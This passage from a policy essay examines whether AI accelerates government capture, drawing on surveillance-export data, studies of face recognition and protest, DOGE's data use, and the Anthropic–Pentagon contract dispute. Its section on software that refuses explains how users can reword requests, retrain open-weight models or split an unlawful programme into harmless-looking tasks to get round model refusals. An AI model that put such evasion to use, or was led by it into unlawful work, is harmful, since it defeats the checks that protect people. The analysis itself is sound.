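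The argument for faster capture assumes a state that can buy AI, connect it to useful records and keep it running, but has so far lacked the staff to use its powers in full. A government too poor to hire inspectors is usually also too poor to keep records worth inspecting. The United States fits the assumption because it has money and enormous databases but, as Rozenshtein argues, too few officials to apply all its laws.

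So the assumptions are consistent, but they mostly describe rich countries, which also tend to have older and stronger courts. Poor countries more often lack the records themselves than clerks to read them. AI helps somewhat, because a model can read scanned handwriting or match misspelt names across two registers, but it can't find a birth that nobody registered or a cash payment that nobody wrote down.

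The opposing case assumes that the state is too clumsy to use AI well for control, but also that judges can extract documents and ministries obey rulings. A state that was clumsy at everything would mishandle court orders as well as police watch lists. Few writers both doubt that AI surveillance works and expect a lot from watchdogs, but anyone who combines the two arguments has to explain why the state would be bad at control and good at complying with courts.

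One plausible explanation is that obeying a ruling is often easier than running a surveillance system. A ruling requires a named official to do one thing, such as restore a grant, while a surveillance system has to produce accurate results about millions of strangers.

The other explanation is that some of the clumsiness is deliberate. Privacy laws keep the tax office's files from the police, so the state is bad at watching people partly because the limits on it work. This makes the opposing assumptions compatible, but it should worry the people who hold them, because a leader who got past the privacy laws would take over a state far more capable of control than it had seemed.

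### Four combinations of control and limits

In the table below, "control" means the ability to monitor and administer, and "limits" means the ability to make the government obey the law. No author sets out predictions for all four combinations, so those in the table are inferences from the two arguments. The choice of countries is also a judgement.

| Control | Limits | Example | Prediction if AI speeds up capture | Prediction if AI slows capture down |
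|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Denmark | Little changes until a leader defeats one major check, then the rest fall fast | Courts and auditors gain at least as much as ministries, so capture becomes less likely |
| Strong | Weak | Hungary under Orbán | The fastest capture, since nobody can block the use of the tools | Exposure can't stop the next step but may cost the leader an election |
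| Weak | Strong | Colombia in 2010 | The government buys the control it lacked before the courts adapt | The slowest capture, since rulings hold and the tools work badly |
| Weak | Weak | Zambia under Edgar Lungu | Foreign suppliers provide most of the missing control | The opposition can still organise, because the tools work badly |

Colombia in 2010 had the combination that the opposing case depends on. Guerrillas still operated in parts of the countryside, so the state didn't control its whole territory. Yet when the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting the very popular president, Álvaro Uribe, seek a third term, he accepted the ruling and left office that August.

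Two EU countries could both buy and run much the same facial recognition technology, but the law stopped only one of them. According to Modern Diplomacy's opinion piece *The Politics of AI Surveillance*, the Czech authorities had to end facial recognition at Prague Airport after six months because it broke the EU's AI Act. Hungary authorised its police in April 2025 to use real-time facial recognition on people attending LGBTQ+ parades, which the piece describes as a violation of the same law.

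The United States doesn't fit neatly into any row, because its capacity for control is strong and, in 2025, its district courts often enforced limits while Congress barely tried. The two sides agree most about Hungary's row, where even optimists expect scrutiny to do little before an election. They disagree most about the rows with weak control, because they differ on whether a government that never built this capacity can buy it.

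### Surveillance imports and the quality of elections

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed evidence on this. It covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI, chiefly facial recognition, to buyers in 136 countries. Software identified the deals in company announcements and news reports, and research assistants checked them. Chinese companies made the most sales (250), followed by American companies (215).

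The researchers then split the importing countries into mature democracies and all others, using a standard score of political institutions. Countries in the second group were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unusual unrest, but mature democracies were not. The second group did not buy more of other advanced Chinese technologies, such as robotics, in those years.

The study measured changes in elections with an index that covers whether the opposition may run, whether the government harasses it, how biased the media are, and whether there is violence or outside monitoring. It compared each country's score in 2005–2007 with its score around 2020. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, countries that bought one standard deviation more Chinese AI during unrest did about 0.56 points worse. That is a big difference, since the index's standard deviation within this group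 is only about 0.6. The estimate ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 after adjusting for total AI imports, unrest, trade and national income. American exports to the same group were associated with a similar but much less certain decline. Among 45 mature democracies, there was no clear decline.

Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, describes this as backsliding in weak democracies, whether the technology came from China or the United States. The estimates don't quite show that, because they group weak democracies with autocracies. A dictatorship whose sham elections get slightly worse therefore counts towards the result, even though that isn't democratic backsliding. The paper also defines "high unrest" as above the median in the text but as one standard deviation above the mean beneath the results, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

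The bigger problem is establishing cause and effect. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Their data on weapons support this possibility, since purchases of Chinese arms rose with unrest in much the same pattern. A ruler determined not to lose the next election may well buy cameras and rifles and harass the opposition in the same year. Another of their tests found that election quality fell in the two years after such imports. That is the order we would expect if the imports caused the decline, but a ruler's plans could still explain both.

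They also found that, in the second group, 1 of the 21 countries that imported heavily during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported lightly. With so few countries, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the imports made no difference.

The result for mature democracies is the most relevant to the dispute over capacity. It fits the view that strong limits make surveillance tools fairly harmless. But these governments didn't buy more of the tools when people protested, so most of them may never have wanted the tools for control. The data can't distinguish limits that held from limits that nobody tested. They also can't show how quickly any change happened, because the main comparison treats about thirteen years as a single change. The data end before governments could use current language models.

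### Two broader comparisons

In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Chehoudi studied 72 countries that published national AI strategies between 2010 and 2023, and found that higher AI development was associated with lower levels of democracy. The study used a two-way fixed effects model, which compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that affected every country in a given year. The result therefore can't simply reflect that some countries have always been more democratic than others. Chehoudi suggests that established parliamentary systems may cope better than presidential ones.

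The method doesn't control for things that changed within one country. India's technology industry grew during the same years in which Modi's government weakened democratic checks, and that would count as evidence against AI in the model even if the two were unrelated. A country's AI development also differs from its government's use of AI, since a country can have excellent AI laboratories and a police force that still uses paper records. Hungary's parliamentary system did little to hold Fidesz back.

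A pilot index of exposure to AI-amplified democratic backsliding scores 27 countries on conditions that AI might make worse. It combines 29 indicators related to AI with 88 on the general health of democracy, grouped under economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarisation. Denmark ranked safest with 86.2 points and China most exposed with 28.6. The ten safest countries are all liberal democracies.

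That ranking is less informative than it looks. Three-quarters of the indicators measure democratic health rather than AI, so healthy democracies were bound to do well. Some positions also depend heavily on how the scores are combined. New Zealand ranks tenth when its five scores are averaged, but nineteenth under a formula that penalises one weak score more heavily. Under state capacity, the index covers the risk that AI outpaces regulators but leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, which worries Forethought and Rozenshtein most. The index may eventually help to show where trouble is likely, but it was not designed to measure whether AI has sped up any government's consolidation of power.

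### Capacity a government can buy

Surveillance systems are not very expensive by the standards of national budgets. Beraja and colleagues could find prices for only about 5 percent of the deals, and among those the median Chinese contract cost $22.5 million. Beraja told Olvera that such systems give cash-strapped governments the deterrent effect of a patrol without having to pay and manage one.

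Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed security officials in many countries, is more doubtful. He told Olvera that agencies often make their systems sound more powerful than they are, and that security forces that don't share data get much less out of them. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians helped officials in Zambia and Uganda spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, still lost the August 2021 election and left office. One defeat doesn't prove that the spying was useless, but buying surveillance technology clearly wasn't enough to keep him in power.

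Contractors can provide staff as well as equipment. A leader may find these staff easier to direct than career officials, because they have less job protection and their employer wants the contract renewed. But they can also leak, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 when he revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance while working for a contractor.

Governments can also get more out of records that already exist. According to Modern Diplomacy, the FBI acknowledged in March 2026 that federal agencies buy people's location data from commercial brokers, which gives the police information they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. Joining up official databases may matter even more. An executive order of March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directed American agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. The stated aim is reasonable,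 and joined records do help to catch fraud. But Feldstein lists separate databases among the reasons surveillance systems perform badly, so the order also removes some of the inefficiency that the opposing case relies on.

It is much harder to buy obedience to the law, because a government that pays a consultancy to audit it can still ignore the findings. Imports are therefore likely to widen the gap between the state's control and the limits on its power in countries where both were weak.

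### Who can get which models, and when

The companies that build the strongest models have them first, and paying customers get access when the models are released. Open-weight models of similar ability follow some months later. A government doesn't automatically get access before its critics. A newspaper can subscribe to a new model on the day of its release, while a ministry has to go through procurement and security checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting before it could support classified American projects.

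Governments can get AI models that newspapers can't. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, under terms that allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Early access to a model that nobody else has is a larger risk, because it would bring a leader closer to the exclusive advantage Forethought describes.

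Most of the paperwork involved in state capture doesn't require the newest model, and DOGE used outdated ones. A leader can run an open-weight model on government hardware, and no supplier can withdraw it. Suppliers have more influence over uses that need the best systems, such as advanced hacking or replacing skilled officials. Even if every leading company refused to help with those, a government would only have to wait until open-weight models caught up and then set them up.

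Few exporters of surveillance AI have refused customers. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, three had announced bans on sales to certain customers. IBM excluded certain kinds of regime, Microsoft excluded police departments and Google excluded all governments. Chinese sales already leaned towards weak democracies and autocracies before the first ban in 2018.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

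In the most prominent refusal so far, Anthropic refused part of a request from its own country's elected government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

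On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove them.

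Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. This is a serious argument in a democracy because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. Officials also doubted that they could depend on the company. Emil Michael, an under secretary, pointed to its ability to change Claude's safeguards and to an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First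 Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty for the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that officials had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security just days before they called Anthropic a national security danger. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on national security systems. Lin said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic so broadly. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*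 (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The judges held, by two votes to one, that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the law without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

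Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The case shows that one supplier can do little to restrain a government. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, so it couldn't enforce them technically, and it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors. Replacing Claude still took effort. The Pentagon allowed itself six months, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration was defending the ban in May while looking for a way to adopt Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, against cyber threats.

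The refusal also made the Pentagon's demand public and brought it before judges, much as officials had alerted the country by resigning rather than carry out Nixon's orders. A government that owns its models would not have to ask a supplier, so no supplier could alert the public by refusing.

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing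 in November. Until the court acts, any company that gets a similar demand from the Pentagon has to assume that it could lose its defence business if it refuses.

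## Whether AI can replace or monitor officials who refuse

Anthropic's refusal became national news, but officials who dislike an order can obstruct it much more quietly. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

A leader could use AI to watch officials so closely that those who would refuse orders comply out of fear, or to do the officials' work so that their compliance no longer matters. Monitoring requires little more than existing tools and access to the right records, but replacement requires software that can do most of a ministry's work and a government willing to rely on it.

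### How officials slow a government

An official can delay an unwelcome order by setting it aside or by insisting on every legal review and notice period the rules require. She can also refuse openly, resign, or leak the order to a reporter or a legislator. Delay and leaking work best when superiors can't tell who is responsible. A minister with 5,000 staff can't know whether a file took six weeks because it was complicated or because someone stalled it, hoping the minister would lose interest. Open refusal and resignation are visible to superiors, but they force the leader to find someone else and perhaps to explain why.

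In 2019 a disclosure secured, or at least sped up, the release of military aid to Ukraine. Congress had approved the aid, but the first Trump administration was withholding about $391 million of it. In August a career intelligence official filed a complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general told Congress about the complaint on 9 September, and the White House released the aid two days later. Lawfare credits a career civil servant's disclosure with drawing sustained attention to the hold, which led to impeachment proceedings. The Senate acquitted Trump, and he stayed in office. The disclosure also depended on an inspector general willing to alert Congress, and Trump has since dismissed many inspectors general.

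In January 2025, David Lebryk, the highest-ranking career official at the Treasury, openly refused to give people working with DOGE access to the system that makes most federal payments. The administration put him on leave, he retired, and the people he had refused got access within days. A judge restricted their access about a week later, after a group of states sued. Lebryk's refusal delayed access only briefly because the administration needed just one person's consent and could replace that person. A disclosure is harder to undo, since dismissing the leaker doesn't make the information secret again.

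Monitoring and replacement would affect these methods differently. The table gives inferences from how each method works, not research findings.

| Method | What monitoring could do | What replacement could do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Show who takes unusually long over certain files | Remove most of it |
| Insisting on procedure | Show who insists, but not make the procedure unnecessary | Speed up the paperwork, but not the notice periods |
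| Refusal | Help the leader avoid giving the order to likely refusers | Remove it, unless the software refuses |
| Resignation | Very little | Make each departure less costly |
| Leaking | Narrow down the suspects | Reduce the number of people who know |

### What merged records could reveal

Maria Nagawa, a researcher at Stanford University, makes the fullest argument that AI can monitor officials. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), she argues that officials can resist abuses of power because politicians can't perfectly observe what officials want or do. States now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can merge and analyse records that were once held in separate systems. Drawing on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, Nagawa concludes that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. She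 wants new legal protections for officials' autonomy that take account of this surveillance.

Merging records can narrow a list of suspects much further than any single record can. Suppose 200 officials could have leaked a memo, and the log of who opened the file clears three-quarters of the innocent ones, leaving about 50 suspects. If printer logs and phone records each clear three-quarters of the innocent officials who remain, the list falls to about 13 and then to about four, few enough for an investigator to interview in an afternoon. This works only if the records are fairly independent and the leaker shows up in all of them. Someone who photographs a colleague's screen might not show up in any.

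Finding a leaker is easier than finding a disloyal official, because leaking is a specific act and disloyalty is much vaguer. A government lawyer who writes "we can't legally do this" may oppose the president or may just be doing her job, and her email would look the same either way. Officials also stop writing what they think once they know that software reads their messages, much as Yang found with censored posts in China. Nagawa's argument therefore seems stronger when applied to what officials do than to what they want. But a leader who doesn't mind punishing the wrong people can still act on a poor guess, and careful lawyers would learn to keep their warnings to themselves.

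Rulers tested officials' loyalty long before they had software. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells a story from the Qin court in ancient China. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some stayed silent and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer, and the rest were terrified of him. Because he had made honesty dangerous, he didn't have to watch anyone in private to learn who would defy him.

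### What is known about monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration tried something milder with job applicants, adding a question to federal applications about how they would advance the president's agenda and policies. A judge paused the question's use in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026). AI would make it easy to score thousands of such answers. Two weeks before the judge's decision, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably don't need the stricter risk controls, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports. There is no public evidence that any agency used AI to grade loyalty.

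The most direct report of AI monitoring concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told some EPA managers in 2025 that Elon Musk, who unofficially led DOGE, and his team were introducing AI to monitor staff, including for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. The EPA replied that it wasn't using AI in personnel decisions made with DOGE, but Common Dreams notes that it didn't directly address whether AI was reading employees' messages. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, opened an investigation after similar press reports about the Department of Veterans Affairs.

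These reports show that managers heard a warning, not that software scanned the messages or that anyone lost a job because of it. The warning could still have frightened people into silence, but some insiders did describe the plan to reporters, which is the only reason the public knows about it.

The evidence on merged records is firmer. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE. The government had given no credible explanation of why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the agency, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The ruling shows that officials could obtain the kind of data Nagawa's scenario relies on more than a year before a court declared the transfer unlawful. It doesn't show that DOGE searched those records for disloyal staff.

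GAO, the congressional audit office, spent 18 months examining how DOGE handled data at several agencies. Four of them gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't engage with the audit at all. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), GAO couldn't tell whether the public's data had been protected.

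The Pentagon has also tried to find leakers with polygraphs. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), drawing on 27 years at the CIA, calls the tests more theatre than fact and warns about the certainty they seem to offer. AI may add to that false certainty. As of July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate how trustworthy staff are, according to declassified slides described by Sternstein (2026) in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?*. Critics say that reading minds from vocal stress or facial expressions has no scientific basis. After reporters asked about the critics' concerns, the agency that vets security clearances said that its current polygraph research included neither generative AI nor language models.

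A log of who opened a file is much better evidence of who leaked it than a nervous voice is. If governments catch more leakers with AI, they will probably do it by linking routine administrative records.

### Which government work AI now does

By 2025 federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, more than double the year before, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). At the Internal Revenue Service, voice bots answer routine questions, models help choose which returns to audit, and AI tools rewrite software written in a 60-year-old programming language. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 54 percent of the Justice Department's listed uses support law enforcement, so agencies that can coerce people already use AI.

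An agent, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, would take on more of a case. The IRS is piloting one for returns that its existing models have flagged as possible fraud. The agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build the case and hand it to an employee once it is ready for a decision. Jim Clifford, the official in charge, gave FedScoop no date for introducing the agent but said that making judgments will always be a human's responsibility (*IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, 2026). Reserving judgments for humans is a choice about how to use the software, and a different official could let the agent close cases too.

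Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Agriculture Department, has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after the staffing cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring of the networks they use. He was describing what he thinks agencies will have to do, not how his department already works. Will also quotes a border agency adviser who disagrees and wants to keep people in the loop.

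### Whether AI took over the work of those who left

OPM counted about 317,000 departures from the federal government and 68,000 hires in 2025, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. GAO, using data from 22 large agencies, counted nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires, including temporary staff. Both counts give a net loss of roughly 250,000 people. According to GAO, the workforce at those 22 agencies shrank by more than 11 percent.

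The known savings from AI are too small to make up for the lost labour. Will reports that a State Department official estimates the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if every remaining federal employee saved as much, AI would replace less than half of the labour lost.

The IRS is a good place to look for AI replacing officials, because it cut more than a quarter of its staff and its chief wants an "AI-first IRS". Its watchdog reported a mostly smooth filing season, but found that the cuts had made it harder for taxpayers to get help (Newhouse, 2026, *Despite taxing year, IRS watchdog reports mostly smooth filing season*). The smooth season may not mean that software filled the gap, because the agency also moved hundreds of employees into vacant roles, and service still suffered (Newhouse, 2026, *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026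 tax season*). It made more than 4,000 hires during the year (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). It also lost 63 people who had been working on AI to the cuts.

*IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found IRS staffing still in line with historical levels, but that many experienced employees had left very quickly. MeriTalk reports that OPM lost 35 percent of its staff, and that 57 percent of those who left had at least 11 years of service. So AI did not take over the work of the people who left, at least not on any scale that the public record shows. Other staff did some of it, and some went undone.

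This may not matter much to a leader who wants fewer refusals. Experienced officials know which procedures apply and which orders are unusual, and the government can lose that knowledge without automating anything. CBPP's *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* recounts that the administration pressured workers, locked some out of their workplaces and paid others to resign, often with money that Congress had provided for other purposes. Losing these workers leaves the government able to do less. Better automation would reduce that loss of capacity, so it could speed up a later purge even though it contributed little to this one.

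### Software that refuses

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful or illegal requests, so a leader who replaced officials with software might still meet refusals. But a model's refusal is a much weaker check than an official's, because the model doesn't resign or call a reporter, and the user can reword the request or try another model. Anyone running an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less.

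The harder problem is that a model often lacks information about how its work will be used. A leader can divide an unlawful programme into hundreds of harmless-looking tasks, and a model that judges each one separately will complete them all. Justin Fox's questions to ChatGPT about the humanities grants were fairly harmless individually, and the unconstitutional part was what the administration did with the list. An employee sorting the same grants might have heard about the plan from colleagues.

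Some lawyers therefore propose law-following AI, which would have legal limits built in. Such a system would need to know enough about the wider purpose of its tasks to recognise when they serve an unlawful programme, and its makers would have to decide whose reading of the law it follows. Rozenshtein mentions the idea among possible remedies but says nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

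The dispute over the Presidential Records Act shows how hard it is to decide whose reading of the law a model should follow. The Justice Department considered the act unconstitutional. Until a judge intervened, a model that followed the department's view would have helped officials delete records, while a model that followed the statute would have overruled the government's own lawyers. A model could have avoided both outcomes by refusing to delete anything until a court ruled, which seems sensible for irreversible actions. But the president who buys the system would have to accept that design, or Congress would have to require it over a likely veto.

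### Decisions the law reserves for people

Some laws require a human decision. German law allows fully automated administrative decisions only if a statute permits them and they involve no discretion. American tax law requires a supervisor to approve many penalties personally and in writing, though it exempts penalties that a computer calculates automatically. Where such rules apply, a leader can't legally replace every official with software, and the officials who remain can still refuse to sign.

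The signature may be a weak check, however. An official who has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Niu recounts that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, case officers could review the files of families whom an algorithm had labelled a high fraud risk, but found it almost impossible to overcome the presumption of guilt that the label created. Rozenshtein warns that human review could become a rubber stamp. To work as a check, it needs enough staff, and they need the time and job security to say no. The cuts of 2025 reduced at least the staff and the time.

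### Whether power passes to whatever writes the drafts

Niu thinks a ruler who delegates to AI may also lose control. In 1380 the founding emperor of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in his own hands. This left him with more documents than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and later emperors mostly approved the proposals. They could always reject a draft, but only by working through the matter themselves, so much of the actual power moved to the people who wrote the drafts.

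If AI drafts orders and summarises files, a president who thinks the whole government follows his wishes may be getting the AI supplier's defaults on thousands of questions he never looks at. Carvao observes in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy* that an agency that changes its supplier may also change what the system detects, downplays or misses.

Niu's statistical test addresses a related claim, that capable digital states make AI failures less visible. In ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident in a country after its online public services improved. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a second version that is significant is based on only six countries. Niu accepts that these states may simply be safer. The test measures online services, not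 AI drafting, so the claim about power depends on the historical comparison.

That comparison is persuasive for routine government but less so for capture. A leader who wants to control the courts cares about perhaps a few dozen decisions, such as which judges to remove, and can read those drafts himself. Mistakes in routine matters such as wetland permits won't stop him. Power could also pass to loyal aides who write the system's instructions, which would keep it close to the leader. Niu's remedies include recording which documents the system left out, requiring a pause before important approvals and attaching a counter-argument to each draft. These would restore some of the friction that reluctant officials now provide, so a leader bent on capture would have little reason to adopt them.

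### Whether officials should be able to thwart an elected government

Voters elect the president, but they can't vote out a career official who quietly blocks his policies. The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning to expand presidents' control over the executive branch, noting that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. By this logic, Rozenshtein writes, AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He rejects the premise and suggests that professional independence and expert dissent may help prevent tyranny.

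A better answer depends on whether the order is lawful. Federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, as EPIC points out. Officials should refuse and report unlawful orders. They can argue against lawful orders they dislike, but should then carry them out or resign. By this standard, secretly stalling a lawful policy is hard to defend, and software that exposed the stalling could serve voters well.

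The distinction is harder to apply at the time, because officials often have to act long before a court rules, as they did with the humanities grants. The most defensible response is to insist on procedure. An official who asks for the order in writing and completes the reviews that the legislature requires doesn't have to decide whether the policy is legal, and the delay gives a judge time to decide. A monitoring system that looks only for slow work would flag both her and a colleague who is hiding the file.

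Officials' resistance doesn't always protect democratic checks. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's government has to work with officials whom Orbán's party entrenched, and they can use the same delays to obstruct the restoration of the courts that voters elected it to carry out. AI tools that overcome obstruction could speed up that restoration, but they could also speed up a later leader's attempt to capture the courts.

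## Whether AI surveillance outpaces the opposition's ability to organise

Officials who might refuse an order work in offices where a leader can already search their records, but citizens who oppose the leader first have to find one another. If enough of them do, their protests can show hesitant legislators, judges and police officers that they wouldn't be alone in refusing. AI surveillance would speed up the erosion of democratic checks if it prevented such protests while the government took over the courts and rewrote the electoral rules.

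### Why protest is a coordination problem

Many people would join a protest of 50,000 but not one of 50, because the police could quickly arrest 50 people. Each person waits for the others, so a protest can fail to start even in a city where many people are willing to join one. Social scientists call this a coordination problem.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will act alone, another will join if one person has already acted, a third needs two, and so on up to someone who needs 99. The first person acts, and the others follow one by one until all 100 have joined. If the police arrest the first person the night before, nobody acts, and if they instead arrest the one who needs 50 others, the crowd stops at 50. Real crowds are less fragile, because many people need about the same number of others to act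 first, but losing a few people at the start can still matter a great deal.

Surveillance can disrupt this process by identifying organisers, so that the police can arrest, threaten or bribe them before a protest. It can also deter everyone else. If fear makes each person in Granovetter's square want one more companion than before, nobody goes first. Stopping organisers requires accurate identification and someone to act on it, while deterrence only requires people to believe that the cameras will recognise them.

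Phones help both rulers and their opponents. Xu (2020) points out that messaging lets citizens share information with one another, while digital surveillance lets a ruler learn what individual citizens think. Without that information, a ruler can't tell whom to repress and whom to win over with favours. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) warns that AI can also identify participants from protest images long after the event, and proposes that researchers study synthetic copies of the images instead.

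### What face recognition did to unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition reduces unrest in China. They took 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. They also searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between security agencies and face recognition companies.

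Local police bought more face recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most unrest would also have the most face recognition, and a simple comparison might make it look as if the technology caused the unrest.

To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather and which the police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 measures, such as rainfall, wind and visibility, that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether equally favourable weather led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

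An increase in face recognition of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. Weather that would normally add eight incidents would then add about six. The estimate covers only the part of unrest that depends on the weather, so it doesn't mean that all unrest fell by a quarter. It is also imprecise, and the published standard error is consistent with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half.

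Cameras made face recognition more effective but had no clear effect on their own. According to the paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in cameras and face recognition together halved the weather's effect, though its coefficients imply a reduction of slightly more than 60 percent.

As a placebo test, the researchers looked at AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought from the same kind of company. If the explanation were that well-run cities had both more technology and calmer streets, these purchases should have shown the same pattern, but they had no significant effect. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and accounting for police hiring barely changed it. The test can't rule out that police who buy face recognition also change their tactics in other ways at the same time.

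Police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol duties. This suggests that software replaced some of the people a ruler depends on, which supports part of the argument for faster capture, although the departments were still hiring.

Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, at least not yet. They treat AI as one part of the state's power to coerce. That part may grow, because police demand helps fund better tools. Companies that won police contracts produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

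### Newer studies of China

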